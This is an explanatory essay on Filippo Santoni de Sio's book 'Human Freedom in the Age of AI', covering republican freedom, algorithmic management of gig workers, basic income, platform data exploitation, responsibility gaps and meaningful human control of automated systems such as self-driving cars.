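# Filippo Santoni de Sio's Human Freedom in the Age of AI

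## The book, its author and the three risks to freedom

*Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024) is a philosophical monograph by Filippo Santoni de Sio, an Italian specialist in the ethics of technology. He argues that artificial intelligence can make people less free at work, in their everyday decisions and in politics, but that people can still protect their freedom if they design AI systems with that aim. Routledge published the hardback on 29 March 2024 and the paperback on 29 August 2025. The book has about 270 pages, divided into four parts and twelve chapters, and Routledge markets it to scholars and graduate students. This account is based on the book's abstract and table of contents, its launch announcement, an interview with Santoni de Sio, and articles by him and his colleagues. When an argument comes from an article, the article's title is given.

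Santoni de Sio studied responsibility before he turned to technology. He studied philosophy at Turin, took his doctorate there in 2008 and stayed as a researcher until 2011, publishing in Italian on moral and legal philosophy unrelated to technology, according to his TU Eindhoven staff profile. Part of that work was on criminal responsibility and how a person's mental capacities, intentions and causal role affect guilt. He continued to work on such questions after moving to Delft University of Technology in 2012. TU Delft's *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio* lists, among many papers on cars and robots, a 2018 article written with Ezio Di Nucci on the case of Parks, who killed while sleepwalking.

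At Delft he taught ethics to engineering students and took up the newer question of who is responsible for what a machine does when nobody is steering it. He worked first on autonomous weapons and then on automated driving. From 2017 to 2020 he co-directed a project on "meaningful human control" of self-driving vehicles. Under such control, a system responds to the relevant human reasons and people remain responsible for what it does, even when nobody operates it directly. He was also rapporteur for a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility. When the book came out he was an associate professor at Delft. He left later in 2024 and is now a full professor at Eindhoven University of Technology.

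The book centres on three risks to freedom, and Santoni de Sio answers each with a demand about how AI systems should be designed. After an introductory chapter, its parts correspond to the risks as follows.

| Part | Chapters | Risk | What AI systems should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI, freedom, and design | 2: limits of universal basic income; 3: the design stance | (general approach) | (general approach) |
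| 2. Freedom at work | 4: algorithmic domination; 5: exploitation of internet users; 6: good work in a pluralistic society | Employers gain new forms of control over workers, which open the door to domination and exploitation | Promote workers' freedom |
| 3. Control and responsibility | 7: four responsibility gaps; 8: meaningful human control; 9: its social dimensions | People become less able to control their decisions and actions and to be responsible for them | Strengthen human control and responsibility |
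| 4. Design for democracy | 10: deliberation and experimentation; 11: aesthetic engagement and anti-power; 12: postcolonial and more-than-human design | Governments and tech companies gain power to steer political debate | Foster free, active and inclusive participation |

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of people, and the chapter on internet users extends the worry beyond employees to anyone whose online activity creates value for a company. By page count, Santoni de Sio gives most room to control and responsibility, about 80 pages against 65 or so for work and 60 for democracy, which fits a career spent largely on that subject. The word "aesthetic" in the title of chapter 11 reflects a newer interest. He is an amateur singer-songwriter and stage performer, and he has begun to study how the performing arts might draw people into political life. (Routledge's web page for the book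 prints "affective" instead.)

### Three ideas of freedom

Each risk is a risk to freedom, a word with more than one meaning. Many readers will think first of freedom from interference, which the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. He contrasted it with positive liberty, which is closer to self-mastery, the rule of a person's reason over their baser impulses. Berlin's division still frames most discussion of the subject, and *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on republican liberty and AI, explains that modern republican theory developed in response to it. (The name refers to a tradition of political thought that includes Machiavelli, not to the American party.) Republicans say that a person is free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in their life without having to answer for it, even if that power is never used. Mondai's *Book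 Launch* (2024), the announcement from the Delft centre that hosted the event, puts this "freedom as non-domination" first among the ideas that Santoni de Sio discusses and connects.

The two views give different results for a warehouse worker with a kind manager. He approves her holidays, leaves her to get on with the job and has never sacked anyone. But he could dismiss her tomorrow without giving a reason, and she would have nowhere to appeal. She is free by the first standard, because nobody is interfering with her. A republican would say that she is not free, because her comfortable position depends on his goodwill. That gives her good reason to please him and to keep quiet about problems such as a broken forklift.

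Suppose she gets a contract under which he can dismiss her only for stated reasons, and a tribunal that can overrule him. He may become a worse boss and give her shifts she dislikes, but under rules that she and her colleagues can challenge. She then suffers more interference than before but less domination. The republican standard is therefore stricter than Berlin's in objecting to power that nobody ever uses, and more permissive in accepting interference that the affected person can control. Maas (2025) makes the same point with the older example of slave and master in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a Delft doctoral thesis that Santoni de Sio helped to examine. Maas argues that people are free as long as any potential interference happens under their own control. The republican view also doesn't condemn every boss. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Marianna Capasso, who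 has also written with Santoni de Sio, allows that authority at work can be legitimate and objects to relationships where one party is structurally subordinate to the other.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, one of the best known, think the republican idea is unnecessary. They argue that the manager's power matters because it makes interference more probable, which a theory of non-interference can already take into account. Republicans reply that even if the manager were so reliably kind that the probability was close to zero, the worker would still depend on his staying that way. The disagreement has practical consequences for AI. If an employer installs software that could track every movement of the staff but hardly uses it, a theory of non-interference gives little reason to object, whereas a republican would object from the day of installation unless the staff had some check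 on its use.

The risk to control and responsibility involves a different idea, free will. Philosophers of responsibility commonly use the term for whatever control over their own decisions and actions people need to deserve praise or blame. The sleepwalker shows how this differs from the other two ideas. No one was obstructing him or had him in their power, yet there is serious doubt that he acted freely in the sense that matters for blame. The warehouse worker, by contrast, is dominated but knows what she is doing and can answer for it. A doctor who signs off an AI system's recommendation that she cannot check is closer to the sleepwalker's position than to the worker's, although she is awake and could refuse.

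Mondai's announcement describes the book as centred on social and political freedom. Free will fits a little awkwardly under that heading, since it is a capacity of individual people, while domination is a relation between them. Maas's thesis offers a way to connect the two. It traces the domination of users by AI developers to three sources: developers make decisions that affect everyone else, society's existing structures leave those affected with little means to contest the decisions, and the opacity of the systems leaves gaps in accountability. On that account, a failure of responsibility contributes directly to domination, because when nobody can be held responsible for what a system does, whoever controls it has unaccountable power over others. Santoni de Sio made a similar connection between the personal and the political in *Humans of TU Delft*, an interview with the university's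 newspaper, Delta, shortly before the book appeared. He granted that it matters how technology widens or narrows an individual's options, or shapes their identity, but he said that people should not look at freedom only at that level, because those who make widely used tools gain power over their users.

### The design stance

Santoni de Sio calls his approach to the ethics of technology the "design stance" in the title of chapter 3. It covers how people should design a technology, as well as how they should judge its effects or compensate those it harms. He contrasts design with compensation most clearly in *The future of work* (2021), an article that he co-wrote. *The future of work* starts from the proposal to pay a basic income to those who lose out as AI changes employment, and argues for going further by governing how the technology develops. Compensation deals with the damage but treats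 the technology as settled. In the Delta interview he objected to this habit of treating technology as something that "will fall from the sky", when people have made it and could have made it differently.

A firm might use a system that scores warehouse staff and assigns their shifts. One can ask whether the scores are fair, who is liable when they are wrong, or what the firm owes to people it no longer needs. From the design stance, one also asks whether the firm should have ordered a system that lets workers see and challenge their scores, and whether the system should have included scores at all.

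This draws on two existing traditions. One of them, value-sensitive design, began in the 1990s as an attempt to bring human values into every stage of the design process systematically. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* explains that its practitioners study both direct and indirect stakeholders, which for a self-driving car would mean both the passenger and the cyclist. They also separate the designers' values from the stakeholders' values, and both from the values the technology explicitly supports. Without that separation, a team can easily mistake its own preferences for everyone's.

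Responsible innovation works on the larger scale of research programmes and public policy. In *Responsible Innovation*, the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven (2021) describes the basic idea as trying to solve large social problems with new functionality that does not create new problems or worsen old ones, staying within ethical principles and the law, and improving the conditions under which everyone involved can act responsibly. According to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he founded the Dutch Research Council's programme in the field. He has also written several papers with Santoni de Sio. The project on automated driving had one of the council's responsible-innovation grants and used value-sensitive design as its method. So Santoni de Sio had been practising something like the design stance for years before he named a chapter after it.

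The term "design stance" can cause confusion because the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used it for a way of predicting what things will do. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven, without knowing anything about its circuits, is assuming that it will work as its makers intended. Dennett placed this between the physical stance, where predictions are based on the laws of physics, and the intentional stance, where they are based on beliefs and desires. He used the term to explain behaviour, without any view about what anyone ought to build, whereas Santoni de Sio uses it in a moral and political sense. The phrase was also familiar at Delft from an article by Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2013), *The design stance and its artefacts*.

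### Design and political conflict

People who disagree about what a technology is for will also disagree about its design, and a design method may not be able to help them. Couriers on a delivery platform want to turn down jobs without a penalty, while the company wants every order to go out immediately. A designer who sets the penalty takes a side, whatever method they use to set it.

Critics of the ethics of technology have made this point in general terms. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough* (2022), a chapter on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, argues that philosophy of technology needs a political turn, not an ethical one. It draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who holds that the final aim of ethics is consensus. If he is right, an ethics of design will tend to smooth over conflicts that people ought to have in the open. *Toward a design philosophy that studies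 the design of artifacts* objects that value-sensitive design cannot get beyond the single artefact to the world around it. Neither text is about Santoni de Sio's book, but both concern the traditions he builds on.

His own republican premises make the difficulty more serious. If the platform hires thoughtful designers and drops the penalty, the couriers are better off, but the company can bring the penalty back with the next update. Because the company can revise even a considerate design at will, the couriers are in the same position as the warehouse worker under the kind manager. Maas similarly concludes that remedies inside the system, such as making AI more explainable or consulting stakeholders in a naive and voluntary way, do not end domination. For Maas, "design for non-domination" has to include the surrounding social, political, legal and economic structures.

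Santoni de Sio's published work partly answers these objections. The complaint about single artefacts is the easiest to answer, because the driving project set out to produce institutional as well as technical guidelines, so "design" already covered more than the car. *The future of work* places the development of AI under an "inclusive and deliberate societal judgment", so engineers and their employers do not have the final say. The article also allows for plural values. It takes from Michael Walzer the idea that different social practices have their own goals and standards, so that a care robot should be judged by the standards of care before those of the market, and from Amartya Sen a concern with what particular people are actually able to do and be. In the interview, Santoni de Sio described engineering itself as a political enterprise and conceded that critical individuals achieve little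 where their social and political surroundings rule certain choices out.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Santoni de Sio has overlooked politics. It is weaker against Rancière's followers, who would focus on the singular phrase "societal judgment" and ask what happens to the people who lose the argument. It also does not explain how a society that has reached its judgment gets a reluctant company to comply. "Anti-power", a term in the title of chapter 11, is the more promising idea here. In republican writing it means power that people hold to resist or prevent domination by others, and it does not depend on agreement. Couriers who can jointly refuse to work under a penalty have some protection against it even if the company never agrees with them.

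## Freedom at work: basic income, domination and exploitation

Couriers who cannot organise a joint refusal might still protect themselves by leaving, if they had enough to live on. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, could give them that. Santoni de Sio devotes chapter 2 to the limits of basic income. In *The future of work*, he, Almeida and van den Hoven had already argued for going beyond basic income when compensating people who lose out to AI.

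### Beyond compensation

That argument begins with the choice of technology. Healthcare robots are among the article's examples, and a care home might plan to buy some that lift residents and remind them to take their pills. Compensation alone would support the carers who lose their jobs, but the home would still buy whatever the manufacturer sells. Capasso, citing both the article and the book, reports the complaint that basic income is fatalistic and does not address workers' real independence.

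Many theories of justice concern how a society distributes what John Rawls called primary goods, which are things like income, rights and opportunities that are useful whatever a person wants from life. A basic income improves the distribution of income. But Walzer judges each practice by its own standards, and money alone cannot meet the standards of care. If the robots leave residents with nobody to talk to, the home gives bad care, however well the state treats its former carers. Sen also considers what particular people can do with the goods they have. A resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke may have the same income and the same voice-operated robot as her neighbour and still be unable to get out of bed because the robot cannot understand her.

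The authors then propose extending the classical idea of capital, which covers machinery, buildings and money, to include mental capacities as a source of value for AI-driven activities. Citizen science is another of their examples. Volunteers who sort photographs of galaxies use their eyes and judgement, and their answers can train software to do the sorting, so whoever owns the computers has supplied only part of what makes the software valuable. The Delft economists Naastepad and Houghton Budd make the related proposal that the true role of capital is to enable human capacities.

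This last step could support a basic income. If nearly everyone's mental capacities have gone into AI, a payment to everyone looks like a dividend on a joint investment. The step does undermine the idea that the recipients have nothing left to offer.

### The republican case for a basic income

The charge of fatalism also does not apply to some of the best-known advocates of basic income. Van Parijs and Vanderborght say that their case for it is "emphatically not based" on the idea that the robots are coming. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit also supports it, and his reasons matter more here because Santoni de Sio shares his idea of freedom. One is that a worker with a secure income can leave a bad employer. O'Shea, in *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, adds that a credible threat to leave can restrain an employer even if the worker never carries it out. Because the payment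 is unconditional, it also frees people from dependence on welfare officials as well as bosses, an argument that a Stanford University table of arguments for basic income credits to Pettit.

The usual objection to relying on the right to quit is that workers can leave any particular boss but not bosses in general. O'Shea quotes Ivor Southwood's comparison with a prisoner whose jailer throws him "a bunch of keys to identical cells". This is a good objection to a bare right to quit, but it works much less well against a basic income large enough for workers to live on without a job. A payment that covers only half the rent would still leave them needing a boss.

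Capasso objects that even a generous basic income, though it protects people from having to work, does not protect them at work. She draws on Alex Gourevitch, who argues that a basic income gives workers little extra bargaining power in small, everyday disagreements. Few people would give up a job they otherwise like over one unfair shift, and money does not replace colleagues or the chance to make something. A later government could also cut the payment.

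These limits are a reason not to rely on basic income alone, but they are no reason to reject it as part of the answer. O'Shea recommends it alongside public services, public ownership and workplace democracy. The political danger is that governments will treat basic income as a substitute for these other measures. Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, distrusts how the technology elite talks about basic income and calls their story "symbolic violence", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination that people come to accept as natural.

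### Management by software

Chapter 4 is about what happens to those who keep working, and its title calls the danger "algorithmic domination". The political theorists Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, define this as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part. By "directly" they mean that instructions can reach the worker without a human having to interpret them or make a decision. They apply the definition to ride-hail drivers and food couriers, using other researchers' studies of companies such as Uber and Deliveroo.

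A driver's evening illustrates Muldoon and Raekstad's analysis. From the moment she logs on, the app collects data on her work, most of which she never sees. The company turns some of it into scores, such as the share of trips she accepts, and passengers add a rating out of five. In one study they cite, drivers whose rating fell below 4.7 began to fear for their jobs. If a passenger gives her one star because of a traffic jam, she has little chance of contesting it.

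The app then offers her a trip at a price that an algorithm has just set. In Rosenblat and Stark's 2016 study of Uber, the driver could see the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so she could not tell whether the trip would leave her an hour from home. She may decline, but if her acceptance rate is low, she can lose a guaranteed hourly rate or have her account reviewed. In Pettit's terms, a choice between X, Y and Z has become a choice between X, Y and Z-minus, where Z is declining the trip and Z-minus is declining it with a penalty attached. The penalty interferes with her choice even if she would have accepted anyway.

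If her scores fall far enough, the company can "deactivate" her, which means she loses her work. Muldoon and Raekstad report that algorithms have deleted workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision. Workers who write in often first get a template answer or a list of automated questions and answers.

Nearly everything in this story also happens in ordinary workplaces, where managers have always controlled information, assigned tasks, and rewarded or punished people for how they did them. Muldoon and Raekstad claim that software extends all these powers. A supervisor can watch only so many people at once, and might make an exception for someone with a sick child, whereas the app tracks everybody and can't make such exceptions. They argue that the software increases domination because it lets a company interfere more with workers' choices without giving workers more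 control over the interference. That premise is empirical and need not be true of every company or every version of an app.

However, workers in the same studies say they like choosing when to log on, and Muldoon and Raekstad accept that this gives them some autonomy. O'Shea points out that drivers have less reason to flatter a manager they never meet, which spares them a humiliation republicans have long complained about. But managers still decide what the algorithm rewards, and they can change it overnight. O'Shea writes that the boss is still there, wearing "the mask of the machine". Tech Policy Press' *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis*, from January 2026, also uses a Human Rights Watch report to dispute the platforms' claim that their algorithms give workers the flexibility they want.

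Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the domination comes from the company's power over its workers and is not intrinsic to the technology. Their best evidence is CoopCycle, a European federation of courier co-operatives with its own dispatch software. That software also uses location data to match couriers with orders and estimate delivery times, but the couriers own the business, so they can decide together what delivery times are acceptable and set up a proper appeal for anyone who gets into trouble. This supports Santoni de Sio's view that people could build these systems differently, though it suggests that ownership may matter more than design. Muldoon and Raekstad are cautious about the remedy, because ordinary companies can pay less and undercut a co-operative, and managers may come to dominate a co-operative whose members do not use their votes.

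### Leaving and complaining

A worker who is unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and Capasso argues that AI weakens both. Some people adapt to the system before they think of leaving. She cites research on job applicants with non-Western names who altered their profiles to try to get past automated screening. Others would find that the next employer has similar software, or that they cannot afford to leave.

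Capasso's main example of voice is a court case in Bologna. In late 2020 unions challenged Frank, the system Deliveroo used to rank its riders by reliability and participation. Riders with better scores had a better chance of future work. The court found that Frank did not distinguish between riders who missed a shift for a trivial reason and those who were ill, caring for a relative or on strike. This was discriminatory, and it also penalised riders for striking, their main form of collective voice. The unions won compensation, but according to Capasso the algorithm stayed the same.

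She concludes that workers need a share in deciding the rules before a system is in place and a way to complain afterwards. European law offers only part of this. The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk, but critics quoted by Capasso fear that employers' assessments of their own systems will become a "tick-box exercise".

Capasso disagrees with Muldoon and Raekstad about who dominates workers. Muldoon and Raekstad think it is the owners and managers, who chose the system and keep it running. Capasso thinks workers may be dominated even where nobody can identify a dominator, because opaque software, the labour market and social norms combine to leave them without power. She cites Santoni de Sio's book in support. Her view fits the Bologna case less well than one might expect, since the riders knew whom to sue. It fits better when an employer rents a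 screening tool from a supplier who cannot fully explain it. But it also stretches the republican idea of domination, which started with masters and slaves, and it is hard to say who should answer for the power if no one holds it.

*Cornelius Castoriadis' agonistic theory of the future of work* makes a different criticism of Santoni de Sio and others who want to build values into technology. It shares his objection to treating technological change as fate, and cites him for it. But it argues that research on design mostly studies how professional ethicists and software designers can prevent harm to users, and says little about how workers themselves change technology. Its example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people around the world do small online jobs such as labelling images. Amazon's software keeps them apart, yet they have formed online communities and built their own tools to win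 back some control. Couriers resist in a similar way on a smaller scale, by riding slowly to avoid distant jobs or by hiding their location. An inclusive design process would have to involve people who are already resisting the design.

### Whether platforms exploit their users

Chapter 5 turns to internet users, most of whom would not say that they were working. In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2024) lists what they contribute: photos, posts, locations, searches, and the labels they give pictures in security checks to prove that they are human. Platforms sell this material or use it to improve their services or target advertising. A single person's data is worth little until a company combines it with everyone else's, using computers and algorithms that the company has paid for.

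Both sides contribute, and the obvious reply to the charge of exploitation is that both sides gain. Users agree to the terms and get search, email and maps for free. Reglitz (2024), in *Private Companies as Standard Threats*, answers that the big companies force people to hand over personal data in exchange for these "free" services. "Force" is a strong word for something many people do gladly. Jonker more carefully says that some users are willing to make the trade, some don't know they are making it, and some would refuse if they had a realistic alternative. It is hard to leave a social network when one's friends are on it, or an email account with fifteen years of messages in it.

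Consent would not rule out exploitation anyway. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may gladly pay a tow truck operator a thousand euros and be better off for it, but the operator has still taken unfair advantage of her. The critic's harder problem is saying what a fair price would be. Suppose a search engine is worth 30 euros a month to a user who does not mind the tracking, and serving her costs the company 3 euros and earns it 10 from advertisers. She gains 30 and the company gains 7, so the company hardly seems to be exploiting *her*.

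Any unfairness in such a case probably lies in who sets the terms. The company can start collecting more data tomorrow, and her only choice is to accept this or leave. Jonker compares this to the weak bargaining position of individual workers, which labour law exists to correct. People resist calling data "labour", Jonker thinks, because scrolling through a feed involves none of the effort or importance that they associate with work. But the bargaining problem is similar, so the remedies may be too, and Jonker favours laws that would make data unions and data strikes possible. A company can ignore one user who withholds her data, but it might respond if a million did so together. Locating the unfairness in bargaining power connects exploitation closely with domination, and it makes the critic's case easier to defend than a claim that every user is owed money.

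The free-service reply fails completely for the authors and newspapers who have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission, because they did not hand over that work in return for a search engine. Their complaint comes close to what Santoni de Sio and his co-authors say about mental capacities, since the models draw value from what these people knew and could do. It is still open whether to treat them as investors, who should get a share, or as workers, who should be able to bargain. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser asks whether platforms have invented a new kind of exploitation or only given old kinds a new form, and the snowdrift example suggests that much of it is old.

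### Good work without agreement

A job can be free of domination and exploitation and still be dreary. Chapter 6 is about good work in a pluralistic society, where people disagree about what makes work good, or whether good work matters much. One carer may see the job as a vocation and another as a way to pay for her climbing trips. This disagreement is a problem for political liberals, who hold that the state should not base its laws on a contested view of the good life. Place observes in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* that many criticisms of AI's effects on work depend on such views, so liberals seem to have to either accept controversial claims or give up the criticisms.

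Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues against the view that someone who loses her job to AI can find the same satisfactions elsewhere, perhaps in better activities. This view overlooks how deeply meaning is embedded in the lives that people actually have. For example, a pottery class would not replace the work that a fifty-five-year-old translator has spent thirty years getting good at. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want to steer AI towards creating more "good jobs". Spencer (2024), in *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, uses their proposal to illustrate the dilemmas of managing the change, which presumably include who decides which jobs are good.

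Walzer offers a partial way round the difficulty. We can judge a robot in a care home by understanding what care is for, without a theory of the good life, and the climber and the carer with a vocation may well agree about what care is for. Sen also helps, because he asks whether people have a real opportunity to do worthwhile work and leaves them free to prefer something else. The American labour republicans of the nineteenth century would have approved, since O'Shea shows that they wanted freedom from bosses and also shorter hours, so that workers had time to develop their abilities outside work.

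But people inside a practice disagree too. One nurse may welcome a lifting robot because it saves her back and gives her time to talk to patients, while another may think that lifting a frightened patient herself is part of the care. The values of nursing will not settle the disagreement, since both nurses are appealing to them. A republican can at least insist that the hospital's management, or the company that sells the robot, should not decide without the nurses. That gives both a say, though one may still end up with a job she thinks is worse.

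## Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

If a lifting robot drops a patient, her family will want to know who is to blame, but everyone involved may have a good excuse. The nurse pressed the right button, the hospital bought a certified machine, and the engineers could not have foreseen how it would react to a frightened patient grabbing its arm. This is a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for what happened but the family cannot fairly or effectively hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, when writing about machines that learn.

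Santoni de Sio had already set out the main ideas of his chapters on responsibility gaps and meaningful human control in articles, which the book seems to follow closely. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites the book for the same four gaps that appear in one of these articles, from 2021. He also quotes a passage on explainable AI from the book that repeats the 2021 article almost word for word, with "I" in place of "we".

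### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several different things, and that AI can undermine each in its own way.

Culpability is blameworthiness for doing wrong, and it depends on what a person intended, knew and could control. Many organisations contribute to a self-driving car, its software may change as it learns from new data, and even its designers may not understand how it reaches a decision. The car may therefore cause an avoidable crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented. Bureaucracies and companies were doing harm for which no individual was clearly to blame long before AI, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A culpability gap matters because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely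 to get compensation. People angry about the harm also have no proper target, so they may look for a scapegoat.

People also answer to each other in less threatening ways. A friend may ask why you turned down a job or took up the guitar, without accusing you of anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the duty to answer at least some of these questions moral accountability. Their example of a gap is a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient. The cause may be technical or commercial, since companies keep some systems secret even though their own engineers understand them well enough. The gap matters even if the diagnosis is correct, because explaining our choices to others helps us understand them ourselves, and people who expect to be asked "why?" tend to take more care.

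Public accountability is the more formal duty of officials to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament. Welfare offices used to rely on case workers who met claimants and had some discretion. When software takes over, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into code and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of systems that some American states used to allocate benefits. A claimant who loses her income because of a wrong database entry may not know which office to complain to. Citizens lose a check on the abuse of power, and agencies find it harder to learn from their mistakes.

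Active responsibility is the duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm, whereas culpability and both kinds of accountability concern things that have already happened. A gap in active responsibility arises when people don't see that they have this duty or cannot fulfil it. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that protecting people's privacy or political freedom is not her job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law of war and still break it because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Engineers are especially prone to this gap because it is often unclear whether they are supposed to be scientists, technicians or business people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believe that nobody had described this gap as such before. It is arguably the most important responsibility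 gap, because closing it prevents some of the harm.

### Answers that go only part of the way

Matthias thought that society must give up either blame or machines that learn, because blame requires that someone could have predicted the outcome, and these machines make prediction impossible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this view fatalism. It overlooks the older versions of the problem and deals only with culpability. The premise that blame requires predictability is also too strong, because a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for sending it.

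Deflationists think that existing moral and legal principles are enough. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas what it means for a system that many parties keep changing is in dispute. A standard of technical feasibility also leaves the decision to experts. Courts used to judge medical negligence by professional opinion alone, but have been moving away from this because a profession may be too conservative or may protect its own members. This is a good reply, though it shows only that a standard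 of care for AI is missing. If public debate could supply one, the two sides would mostly agree.

Others want to fix the problem with better explanations of what an AI system did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider these useful but neither sufficient nor necessary. An explanation that a few specialists reach months after a crash would not have helped anyone prevent it. And the commander is to blame even though nobody can explain his weapon, because he knew that nobody could. They use the term "technical solutionism" for the belief that a technical improvement alone could settle the matter.

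The legal version relies on new liability rules, such as compensating victims without proof of fault or making machines legal persons that victims can sue. Victims could get paid under these rules, but nobody would have to explain anything or behave differently, and a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Santoni de Sio objected to basic income on similar grounds.

### Tracking and tracing

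Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a more complete answer. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 promoted it from 2013. Its supporters argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to has no meaningful control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), which Santoni de Sio co-wrote, explains that many governments liked the idea because it left room for some autonomy in weapons and did not require diplomats to agree on what "autonomy" meant. But nobody had a detailed theory of meaningful human control.

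In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built an account of such control from work on free will, drawing on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes such as genes and upbringing. If responsibility does not require a special power to escape causes, then handing a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility for it.

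They chose the compatibilist theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who say that a responsible person has "guidance control" over what she does. Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to her action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger in the street fails this condition if he knows he ought to help but can't go out. Second, the process must be her own, which requires her to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well and still fail this second condition, because the reasons are someone else's.

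Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines, which they treat as part of the process through which people act. When a general sends out an autonomous drone, the drone's software is part of the process that leads to the attack, and we can ask whether the whole process meets the two conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recast responsiveness to reasons as *tracking*, a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Their example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow and not the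 animal. A system under meaningful human control has to track both the morally relevant facts and the relevant reasons of the people behind it. If there are children at the target, the drone must detect them, and the attack must change because the humans have a reason not to kill children. The system need not be infallible, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold for its reliability.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into *tracing*. Philosophers already used the term for cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive. When a machine has many makers and users, its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the machine can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour.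 The same person has to meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both.

The 2018 article does not specify whose reasons a system should track. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) addressed this by ordering reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Their example was cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more distant in time, such as her plan to get home safely or a society's traffic norms. Kozlovski describes their toy rule for combining them, in which the car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one.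 For example, when Lucy wants to drive, the car switches to manual driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again because her wish to steer now conflicts with safety.

The rule works for Lucy, but a more distal reason is not always more important. A passenger having a heart attack has an immediate reason to go faster, which should probably override a general norm about speed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the question of which distal reasons a car should follow to public debate, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree.

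### A crash

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the network behind an automated car: a driver, a manufacturer, the companies that supply its software, other drivers whose data improve it, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Suppose such a car meets a man on an unlit road, pushing a bicycle with a ladder strapped to it. The supplier's software was trained to recognise people mostly from daytime recordings. It classes him as roadside clutter, so the car does not slow down. The driver looks up when an alarm sounds one second before the impact, which kills the man.

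The driver's plan was to get home without hurting anyone, and the traffic rules exist partly to protect people like him. Yet the car would have done the same on an empty road, so it failed to track the driver's reasons or society's. If the manufacturer had asked for less braking at objects the car could not clearly identify, because customers complained about jerky rides, the car would have responded to the manufacturer's reason. Whether tracking failed therefore depends on whose reasons should count, and deciding that is harder when a company is in control. The example at least shows that the driver was not the only person who shaped what the car did.

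Tracing fails more clearly. The driver knew people would blame her if she hit someone, but nobody had taught her what the automation could not do, and hardly anyone could take over in one second. The supplier's engineers knew the software was weak at night, but they assumed she would be watching the road. The manufacturer's managers thought official approval settled the matter, but the agency had given it without seeing the supplier's data. No one had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, so there is a culpability gap, and blaming the driver alone would make her a scapegoat.

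The driver also cannot tell the dead man's wife why the car didn't stop, and the agency cannot explain to parliament why it approved the car. These are gaps in moral and public accountability. The gap in active responsibility arose months earlier, when the engineers decided that someone else was responsible for night driving.

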